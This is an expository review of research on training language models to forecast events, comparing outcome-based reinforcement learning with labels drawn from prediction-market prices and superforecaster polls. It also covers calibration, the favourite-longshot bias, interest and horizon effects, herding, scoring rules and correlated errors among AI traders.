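Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on simulated data. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true probability, and trained a minimal model to pick a probability between 1% and 99%. With standard GRPO, the model learned to answer 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239. When GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the error was 0.002.

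They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The labels came from laboratory experiments, and the model was tested on genes it hadn't trained on. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of predictions on the right side of 50% was about the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only this share would have missed the problem.

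Leaving out the division fixes the problem. PPO and RLOO, two other common methods that don't have this step, also produced well-calibrated models in both tests. Bereket and Leskovec considered training on estimated probabilities instead of outcomes, which is how proxy labels are used. They pointed out that good estimates may not be available in advance, and that this approach limits a model's opportunity to become more precise than the estimates.

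In the October 2026 note, Levy wrote that the division weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. The division could explain why the model trained on coin flips did poorly at arithmetic, because it would have pushed the model towards 100 on a problem with an answer of 60. It is a less natural explanation for the models that answered 50% to everything, because it usually pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

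### Training on outcomes alone

Developers can train on outcomes without waiting for new events to resolve, because a language model doesn't know about events after its training data ends (its knowledge cutoff). They can ask it about events that have happened since and grade its forecasts immediately, as long as the articles it reads were published before the forecast date. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the newest models have the latest cutoffs, which leaves fewer events to ask about.

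Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and later on a set that also included 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, and all the test forecasts were for dates after the last training question resolved. Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. For example, it reasoned that President Trump was very unlikely to say "Ukraine" 20 or more times at a press event, but gave a probability of exactly 0.

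This model gave probabilities below 10% or above 90% in 39.3% of its forecasts. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The team added penalties for such text and also tried ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing.

ReMax with 10,000 questions reduced the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199 on 1,265 test questions. Adding the 100,000 generated questions and combining seven answers to each test question reduced it to 0.190. This was significantly better than o1, a much larger model from OpenAI, which scored 0.202, but worse than Polymarket prices from the same moments, which scored 0.151. The result is a counterexample to Levy's claim that outcome-trained models are weaker than larger untrained ones, which Levy attributed to noise in outcomes.

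Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got a larger improvement from fewer questions in *Future-as-Label*. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, using GRPO without the division. Its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times larger but did not get this training, scored 0.211. The training forecasts ended in January 2025 and the test forecasts began in February. Because some questions ran for weeks, a few training questions may have resolved during the test period.

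Much of this improvement may have come from better calibration, since the model's calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Before training, miscalibration alone would have added at least about 0.047 to the Brier score, because the average of the squared calibration gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap (0.218²). Any resolved question can help correct a general error like this, so 5,120 questions could be plenty.

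Another way to reduce the effect of outcome noise is to change the questions. A model with poor reasoning can easily get a yes/no question right by luck, and training then reinforces that reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses questions that ask for a name or place, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, because poor reasoning rarely produces the right answer to them. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is correct, and the Brier part of its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

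Chandak and colleagues generated 52,183 of these questions from about 248,000 news articles and trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, on events up to April 2025. On events from May to August, its accuracy and calibration were competitive with those of much larger commercial models. Many of the generated questions revealed their own answers, and training on these made the model worse at forecasting. Even with those giveaways removed, the team needed three times as much data and computing power to match the results they got with all their quality filters.

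Some of the 2026 results come from companies testing their own systems. In March, the forecasting company Mantic reported one in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 outcomes, again without the division. On a Metaculus test where answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. However, the test questions were from the second quarter of 2025 and the training questions ran until December of that year, so the model could have learned about later events that helped it answer the test questions.

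*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) avoids this problem because its last training label dates from December 2023 and its first test forecast from May 2025. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the stock returns of large US companies beat all the leading models in the test. So training on outcomes also works for numerical forecasts of very noisy quantities.

These projects used between about 5,000 and 110,000 questions, compared with Levy's 512 prices. The break-even calculation predicts a difference in this direction, but the comparison doesn't show how much faster a model learns from prices. Levy measured agreement with prices, while most of the others measured accuracy against outcomes, and the models, questions and news sources also differed. None of these projects ran a direct test, which would train the same model on the same questions, once with prices and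 once with outcomes, and score both versions on later outcomes.

Market prices could also speed up learning by giving feedback more often. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that an outcome arrives only once and reveals little about which search or reasoning step helped, while a market price updates continuously. Developers can also combine prices with outcomes.

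The successes with outcome training all involve questions that resolve quickly. The questions in *Future-as-Label* took from a few days to several weeks to resolve. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a model to search for information while hiding market prices from it, uses forecasts made 7 to 90 days before resolution. Developers can't yet collect any outcomes for questions about 2040.

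## Which biases do markets, superforecasters and experts pass on?

The examples so far have used invented biases, such as a crowd that forecasts 35% when the right probability is 30%, but researchers have measured some real ones. These differ by source, topic and time to resolution, and a model given the topic and the date can learn each one separately.

### Cheap contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket

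The favourite-longshot bias is the oldest known bias in betting prices. People pay too much for bets on unlikely outcomes and too little for bets on likely ones, so a price read as a probability is too high near 0% and too low near 100%.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) tested whether traders overpay for unlikely outcomes on Kalshi, a federally licensed US prediction market where people trade for real money. They used prices from the last ten days of trading for 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees.

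That sounds like a disaster for anyone who wants to use the prices as labels, but most of the drama comes from dividing by a small number. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake, and the probability is off by only two points. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the gap between win rate and price, both in percentage points:

gap = −1.74 + 0.034 × price

On this line, events priced at 5% happen about 3.4% of the time, events priced at 95% happen about 96.5% of the time, and the gap between price and frequency disappears near 50%. A model that learned to forecast 5% instead of 3.4% would add only 0.00025 to its Brier score. By the break-even formula from the previous section, and ignoring the scatter in prices, outcomes would become better labels than prices after about 135 comparable questions. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a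 rare event would be using a probability almost 50% too high.

In Bürgi and colleagues' model, modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to make people overpay. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found in 41.6 million Kalshi trades that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". If so, labels taken from market prices will tend to overstate the chance of unusual events.

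On Polymarket, the result depends on how one counts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades up to March 2026. Polymarket groups related markets into events, so the 2024 presidential election was one event with a separate market for each candidate. For purchases below 10 cents, they found:

| What counts equally | Return on money paid | Win rate minus price |
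|---|---|---|
| All purchases, pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each market | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

The pooled return is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. In the middle row, the return is negative while the average gap is positive, because errors in the cheapest contracts produce huge percentage losses. A developer who makes one training question from each market uses the same weighting as the middle row, where cheap contracts were, if anything, priced slightly too low. All three gaps are under a quarter of a point, so this part of the bias would hardly show in a trained model.

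The topics differ much more. In politics, cheap contracts lost 16% when each market counted equally and 46% when purchases were pooled. In sports they made money by both measures, though neither gain was clearly different from zero. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Polymarket's prices for basketball games were well calibrated. A correction fitted on earlier games improved them little when tested on 1,136 markets from the 2026 season.

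*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares Kalshi and Polymarket using a calibration slope. A slope of 1 is perfect, a higher slope means that prices are too close to 50%, and a lower one means that they are too extreme. Slopes ranged from 0.93 to 1.83 for political markets, depending on the time left until resolution, and from 0.69 to 0.97 for weather markets within 48 hours of resolution. If the slopes apply to log-odds, as is usual, a price of 12% would mean a true probability of about 2.5% at the highest political slope and about 20% at the lowest weather slope. No single correction would work for both, and a model trained on both sets of prices would learn to forecast too close to 50% on elections and too extremely on short-term weather.

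### Money locked up until resolution

In every domain that *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* covers, prices were more compressed towards 50% when resolution was far away. One reason is that traders have to pay now and get nothing back until the market settles, unless they sell their position first.

Suppose a trader is certain that an event won't happen and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. The contract costs p for "yes" and 1 − p for "no", and it settles in T years. Buying "no" pays $1 at the end. The same money left in the bank grows to (1 − p) × 1.04ᵀ. The trade is only worth making if

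p > 1 − 1 / 1.04ᵀ

The threshold is 3.8% for a one-year contract and 32% for a ten-year contract. If a ten-year contract is priced at 30%, even a trader who knows the event won't happen earns more from a savings account than from betting against it. For the fusion question from the first section, which could stay open for fourteen years, the threshold is 42%.

The problem is worse when traders aren't certain. Suppose again that the market resolves in ten years, so a dollar paid then is worth 67.6 cents now, and that every trader believes the probability is 12%. Buying "yes" makes sense only below 0.12 × 0.676, or 8%. Buying "no" makes sense only when it costs less than 0.88 × 0.676, which happens when the "yes" price is above 41%. Nobody has a reason to trade between 8% and 41%. Most of that range is above 12%, so the pricing errors tend to be towards 50%.

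*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. The "no" side traded at around $0.96 for months, and a buyer at that price earned about 4.2% by waiting. Taken at face value, the price implies a 4% probability of the Second Coming within the year, and a developer who used it as a label would teach the model to assign 4% to events that aren't going to happen.

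Gebele and Matthes treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. To estimate the discount, they used contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and never sharply reversed. Near-certain contracts trade at lower prices when settlement is further away, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that pattern. But some of the contracts they used may have been cheap because traders had real doubts, and excluding the ones that reversed removes the cases where those doubts were justified. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining uncertainty about the outcome would make their discount too large.

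Kalshi has paid interest on some positions since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025 (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). Kalshi's rate can change, while Polymarket introduced a fixed 4% for selected long-dated markets only. If the platform pays the same rate as the bank, the threshold in the example falls to zero. But a trader who expects 7% a year from shares still has a reason not to trade. If the price stays flat and the position earns 4% interest, that trader would leave alone a ten-year price of up to about 29%, compared with 49% if the platform paid nothing.

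According to Maresca, Page and Clemen estimated the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 points for distant events on Intrade, an older exchange. Maresca himself found a much smaller bias, 0.72 points, in simulated markets where language models traded over a horizon of either four days or two years. Paying interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. In a simulation the experimenter knows the true probability, but language models may trade more sensibly than people, and this simulation didn't test horizons as long as ten years. When Maresca wrote, nobody could run the same test on real markets because no contract lasting much over a year had both opened and resolved under the new rules.

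This bias is largest on long-term questions, where proxy labels are most needed. A developer can check 30-day market prices against outcomes, find them nearly perfect, and then train on ten-year prices that are off by tens of percentage points.

### Whose belief is a price?

The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a market price can differ from the crowd's average belief, even when everybody trades honestly and waiting costs nothing.

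In his model, each trader has the same amount of money, doesn't mind risk, and puts all of it on whichever side looks cheap. Let the price be p and let s be the share of traders who think the event likelier than p. Each of them can buy 1/p "yes" contracts. Each of the others can buy 1/(1 − p) "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so

s / p = (1 − s) / (1 − p)

which gives s = p. A price of 30% therefore means only that 30% of the traders believe the probability is above 30%. If those people are barely above it and everyone else is sure that the event won't happen, the average belief is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they are all certain that it will happen and everyone else is just below 30%, the average is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. In general the average belief can lie anywhere from p² to 2p − p².

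This is a worst case. Bürgi and colleagues recount later work showing that the price equals the average belief if traders choose their bets to maximise the logarithm of their wealth and beliefs are spread symmetrically. Other standard attitudes to risk don't give that result.

Manski's point matters less for training than it first seems, because a label has to match how often events happen, which it can do without matching anyone's average opinion. The point does matter to a developer who wants the model to report what informed people believe, for example about a question that will never resolve, where no frequency is available.

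### Thin trading and manipulation

Market prices also depend on how much people trade. In Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data, which already excluded contracts with under $1,000 of trading, the median contract had a total trading volume of $8,982. The favourite-longshot bias was strongest in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but it appeared in every fifth, and above the lowest fifth it didn't reliably shrink as volume rose. A developer who filters out thinly traded markets will therefore keep most of the bias.

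Market design matters more when there are few traders. Atanasov and colleagues report an experiment in which the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned over 1,300 forecasters to two kinds of market on the same 147 questions. Forecasters in one traded with each other, while those in the other traded with the automated market maker described in the first section. The automated version was more accurate, particularly on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened, when an ordinary order book may contain only a stale price.

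Traders can also move the price in a thin market cheaply. In the first section's example, buying 100 shares raised the price in a new Good Judgment Project market by ten points. The shares cost an average of $55.02 each, so if the true probability was 50%, the buyer's expected loss was about $500 out of a starting balance of $10,000, all in play money.

In the laboratory market described in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, 2006), some traders earned extra if the price ended up high. The other traders allowed for this, and prices were no less accurate than in a market without manipulators. But in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on the forecasting site Manifold and found that the effects on prices, though somewhat faded, were still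 visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to move.

These results are consistent if correction depends on someone noticing and having a reason to act. Random pushes like Rasooly and Rozzi's would be harmless in a large training set because the upward and downward ones cancel out. A campaign always pushes in the same direction, so a model would learn the resulting bias like any other.

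### Why averages of superforecasters are timid

Forecasters in a poll don't stake money on their probabilities, so they don't give up interest while waiting for a question about 2040 to resolve. Averaging their answers creates a different problem.

An average of forecasts can be underconfident when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% on a question, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces would arrive at 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3 and together they give odds of (7/3)² = 5.44 to 1.

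Extremising tries to put this back. With an exponent of 2, the formula from the first section gives

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 84%

which is exactly right here. If both people had read the same article, the right answer would have been the plain average, 70%. The Good Judgment Project fitted its exponents to earlier seasons and got 1.32 for teams of superforecasters but 1.5 for ordinary teams, presumably because each superforecaster already held more of the available evidence. The larger exponent turns the 12% from the first section's example into 4.8% instead of 7%.

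The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, but it should push them away from wherever the forecasters started, and the difference matters a good deal for rare events. If a type of event happens 5% of the time, and two people with separate evidence have each moved up from 5% to 12%, each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.6, and together they give 26%. Extremising the average would instead lower the label to 7% or less, and a model trained on it would learn to treat warning signs as reassuring.

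An exponent fitted on one sort of question may therefore be wrong for another, and the Good Judgment Project chose its questions selectively. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that the organisers wanted questions that would resolve soon and were neither hopeless nor trivial, so they chose ones that their question writers put between 10% and 90%. Over four years and more than 400 such questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which is strong evidence of its skill on questions of this kind.

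Philip Tetlock co-led the Good Judgment Project, but he and his colleagues openly acknowledge its limits on rare events. They write that nobody has tested whether the project's methods of selection and training produce teams that can handle extreme risks, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They were replying to Nassim Taleb and co-authors, who had called the whole programme a masquerade, but the two sides disagree less about calibration on very rare events than that word suggests. It could take centuries to find out who forecasts such events well.

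### Experts and the pace of AI

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported the longest test of expert forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The test used predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, even decades ahead, but did no better at predicting changes to national borders.

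AI has given a quicker and harsher test. The 2022 tournament on existential risk, which the first section mentioned, included questions about how well AI systems would do by the middle of 2025. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the results. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
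|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. On the Olympiad question, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%. If a developer had trained a model to match the superforecasters' forecast exactly, its log loss would have been 3.77 once AI systems reached gold in July 2025. Matching the experts' forecast would have given a log loss of 2.45, and answering 50% would have given 0.69.

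The four misses were all in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because all of them follow from AI improving faster than people expected. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave that a one-in-ten chance would miss on all four at once, one time in ten. The forecasters who missed on AI were too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate progress in every field. Still, superforecasters missed by more than experts in the subject did. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change slowly, and that habit hurt their accuracy more than it hurt the experts' on these questions.

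The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-run questions. Accuracy on those questions wasn't correlated with any particular view of the long-run risks, so at least in this tournament it didn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

That leaves a developer choosing between forecasts when the evidence can't show which is better. The tournament's median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both groups had hardly changed their forecasts after months of reading each other's arguments. The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', and a model would learn whichever one the developer picked.

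The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the choice of forecasters. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It reached a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated only in 2116, 69 years later, though the two events sound nearly the same.

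The difference can't come from which experts were asked, so it must come from the definitions or from how people respond to them. If a developer turned both answers into labels for 2050, one label would be above 50% and the other well below it. A flexible model would learn to associate the word "occupation" with low probabilities. It could then give either answer to a question about AI "replacing human labour", depending on which wording the question resembles.

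### Markets against polls on the same questions

The fairest comparison between sources comes from the Good Judgment Project's last season, in which four groups answered the same 136 questions. Atanasov and colleagues give these Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters instead of ordinary forecasters lowered the score by about 0.045 (lower is better), a clear difference. Using a poll instead of a market lowered it by 0.015, which could be chance. A plain average of the superforecasters' latest answers, with no weighting or extremising, scored 15% better than the project's full algorithm did on the ordinary crowd. On this evidence, a developer who can afford only one improvement should choose better forecasters.

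The superforecasters weren't randomly assigned, though. Most of them chose their format or stayed with their existing one, so people may have ended up where they did best. The comparison also hides a difference in calibration. The two superforecaster groups were about equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but the market had more than twice the calibration error, 0.021 against 0.009. A model trained on forecasts copies their calibration error, and more training questions don't average it away.

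Earlier work from the same project compared team polls with markets in which people traded with each other. The markets were less accurate than the polls when resolution was months away and about equally accurate in the last few weeks. Traders used play money, so they weren't giving up bank interest, but each had a limited balance, and money tied up in a long-running question couldn't earn anything on a shorter one. For a label about 2040, a poll looks like the safer source if someone is willing to run one.

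### Questions that no crowd forecasts

Most questions never get a forecast. Of the 591,187 resolved Polymarket markets that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used, 52% were about sports, 35% about cryptocurrency, 4% about politics and 0.6% (3,656 markets) about technology. In Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data, the most common lifetime for a market was 24 hours, which is long enough for a question like the next day's highest temperature in a city.

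A listed market may have no usable price. Jia and colleagues catalogued 3.29 million Polymarket markets up to September 2026 and found recorded trades for 74% of them. Some of the remaining markets are missing their trade records, and others apparently never had a trade.

Superforecasters fill different gaps, but on a much smaller scale. The Good Judgment Project resolved 482 questions in four years. It left out nearly all events that its question writers thought were less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so it offers hardly any labels for unlikely disasters or near-certain events. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel does cover distant events, but with only five or six questions a month. At that rate, matching the 5,120 training questions in *Future-as-Label* would take 71 to 85 years.

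The remaining questions are mostly ones an exchange can't settle, including those from the first section whose conditions weren't met or whose answers are disputed. To label one of these, a developer has to hire forecasters, and has no trading record or past accuracy on similar questions to judge their answer by.

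## What do herding and AI traders do to the label?

Developers who train on crowd forecasts rely on a large crowd to cancel out its members' mistakes, which works only if the mistakes differ. If one forecaster is 10 points too high and another is 10 points too low, their average is right, but if both are 10 points too high because they read the same article, the average is also 10 points too high, and adding a third person who read that article won't help.

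### How many forecasters is a crowd worth?

Suppose that each of n forecasters makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, then divides by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding people shrinks only the last term. At ρ = 0.5, ten forecasters have a variance of 0.55σ² and a thousand have 0.5005σ², so the other 990 people reduce the variance by only 9%. If each forecaster is typically off by 20 points, the average is typically off by:

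| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.1 | 8.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 0.3 | 12.2 points | 11.0 points |
| 0.5 | 14.8 points | 14.1 points |

Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent people would do equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

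At ρ = 0.5, this is 1.8 for ten forecasters and 2.0 for a thousand. It can never exceed 1/ρ.

For training, shared errors do lasting harm only if the crowd repeats them across similar questions, which gives its labels a conditional bias.

### Seeing other people's forecasts

People who copy each other can end up with the same errors. In an information cascade, they reasonably ignore their own information because other people's choices seem to be better evidence.

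Suppose many people guess in turn whether an event will happen. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each sees the earlier guesses but not the clues. If the first two people say yes, the third should also say yes, even if their own clue points to no, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position.

The first two clues are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they conflict and cancel out, and the process in effect starts again, assuming the second person follows their own clue when it conflicts with the first guess. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9 out of 58 cases, or 16%. If a hundred people guessed without seeing each other's answers, the majority would almost never be wrong.

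Stating probabilities makes a full cascade less likely. If the first person says 70%, the second can say 84% or 50% depending on their own clue, and the third can work out what that clue was. This only works if people know how much of a displayed forecast is new evidence and how much repeats earlier forecasts. In a market, a trader whose forecast differs only slightly from the price may not trade, because fees would exceed the expected profit.

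Experiments show that seeing other people's estimates can hurt or help. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues paid students to answer factual questions several times. When students could see each other's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but their average didn't become reliably more accurate. Simon Farrell replied the same year that individual students did become more accurate, which matters for informing people but not for making a label from their average.

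Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that social influence could also improve a group's average estimate. The average improved when everyone had equal influence, because the people who started closest to the truth changed their answers least. When one person was much more visible than the rest, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

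A narrower spread of forecasts doesn't prove that herding has damaged a label. Suppose the right answer is 20% and three people forecast 20%, 25% and 60%, which average 35%. If only the third person moves, going halfway to the average, the new average is about 31%. The forecasts are now closer together, and their average is closer to the right answer.

Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold is the clearest evidence from real platforms that a displayed forecast influences later ones. The effects of random trades were still visible after 60 days. Some traders on Polymarket also copy the trades of wallets that have made money. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) found that a wallet's past profits don't necessarily mean that it will keep its advantage or that copying it will be profitable. Copying a lucky wallet adds money to its side of the bet without adding information.

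### Scores that reward copying and exaggerating

Scoring rules on forecasting platforms can also encourage herding. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that when a platform compares each person's Brier score with the average of everyone else's, someone who knows nothing about a question should copy the crowd's average instead of leaving the question blank.

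Suppose three people forecast 10%, 30% and 50%, and a fourth copies their average, 30%. If the event happens, the three have an average Brier score of 0.517 and the copier gets 0.490. If it doesn't, they average 0.117 and the copier gets 0.090. The copier scores better by 0.027 in both cases, a gap equal to the variance of the three original forecasts.

Copying makes the crowd slow to react to news. Suppose ten people forecast 30%, and another 20 copy them. News then raises the right answer to 60%, and the original ten update while the copiers don't. The average rises only to 40%, and the median stays at 30%. Platforms can reduce this problem by giving more weight to recent forecasts, as Metaculus does.

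Prizes can have the opposite effect. A forecaster who needs to finish in the top three has little reason to agree with everyone else, because an unusual forecast that turns out right helps more than a slightly better average score. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfectly informed forecaster competing with 30 others on five questions. The forecaster had a 13.5% chance of a top-three place when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. The benefit of distorting one forecast was much smaller in tournaments with ten or more questions.

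Sempere and Lawsen also found a flaw in the score that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used at the time. It averaged a person's Brier score over the days that a question was open, so a forecast made in the first two weeks counted fully if the question resolved then, but for only 2/52 if it stayed open for a year. Take an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance after that, on a question that otherwise closes after a year. The expected penalty for forecasting p in those two weeks is

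0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest at p = 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. A model trained on early forecasts from such a platform would learn to overestimate the chance of sudden events. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that its separate platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule, so its forecasts don't have this problem.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest weighting early forecasts by the question's full planned length, which makes the score proper. They also suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, and paying groups for their joint accuracy so members have a reason to share what they know.

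### How much of the trading is automated?

People on these platforms now compete with software. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, examined 1.65 billion Polymarket trades from September 2025 to August 2026 in *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026). It classified a wallet as machine-run if it placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. These wallets were 0.5% of the total, but they made 63% of the trades and moved 28% of the money.

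Their share of the money was 55% in markets within 15 minutes of settling and 16% in markets more than a week from settling, so long-range prices depend less on this sort of trading.

Most of these programs probably profit from speed, not forecasting skill. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Bloomberg journalists Silverman, Popper and Patino counted wallets that traded very often as bots, and found that they had made $131 million since the start of 2025. The researcher Joshua Della Vedova, whose definition they used, found that bots did better by trading earlier and at better prices, while ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often. But over nine days in August 2026, the wallets that Bitquery classed as machine-run lost money even before fees.

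Neither count measures how much trading uses AI forecasts. A simple program that reacts to bitcoin prices counts as a machine, while a language model that spends ten minutes researching a question and trades twice a day would probably count as a person.

One of these AI traders is FutureSearch, a forecasting company that bets on Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the price. Its $100,000 portfolio gained 6% between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The same article reports that a developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus tournament. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), researchers gave language models real money to trade on both exchanges.

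Members of the public can now do something similar through the investing app Public, which lets its users' AI agents trade on Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Hedge funds are testing models on Kalshi too, and institutional trading there rose by 4,124% in six months. However, an economist cited in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) thinks most of the growth came from parlays, which are bundles of bets that pay only if all of them win.

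Preseen cofounder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket. He sells such a system, so he isn't a neutral source. But if he is right, the accuracy of labels taken from market prices will increasingly depend on whether different AI systems make different mistakes.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three models with this correlation are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

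This exaggerates how many mistakes the models share, because their errors include the randomness of the outcomes. If two forecasters both know the exact probability of every event, their errors against the outcomes have a correlation of 1, even though neither has made a mistake.

The Metaculus crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.084. If this was all unavoidable noise and the models knew nothing that the crowd didn't, we can roughly correct for the noise by subtracting 0.084 from the variance of each model's errors and from the covariance of each pair's errors. This leaves an average correlation of about 0.5, so the three models are still equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

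The models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average. This shared bias matters more for labels than the correlation does. In Bartlett's Kalshi data, from the previous section, traders also bet too much on "yes", so adding these models to that market could worsen an existing bias.

Part of the similarity between models may come from how developers train them. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, simulated markets in which copies of a small language model bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies were 66% to 70% accurate, compared with 70% for a single copy.

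The correlation between models from four different developers was 0.40. Begin and colleagues also compared versions of the same model before and after preference optimization, a common training step that makes a model favour the kinds of answers that people or other models have rated highly. This step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have inflated all these figures, and none were forecasting questions.

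*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used forecasting questions from Manifold. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the simple average of 15 language models had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Fitting a weight for each model on earlier questions improved the score to 0.241. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, and a model's individual accuracy had almost no effect on its weight.

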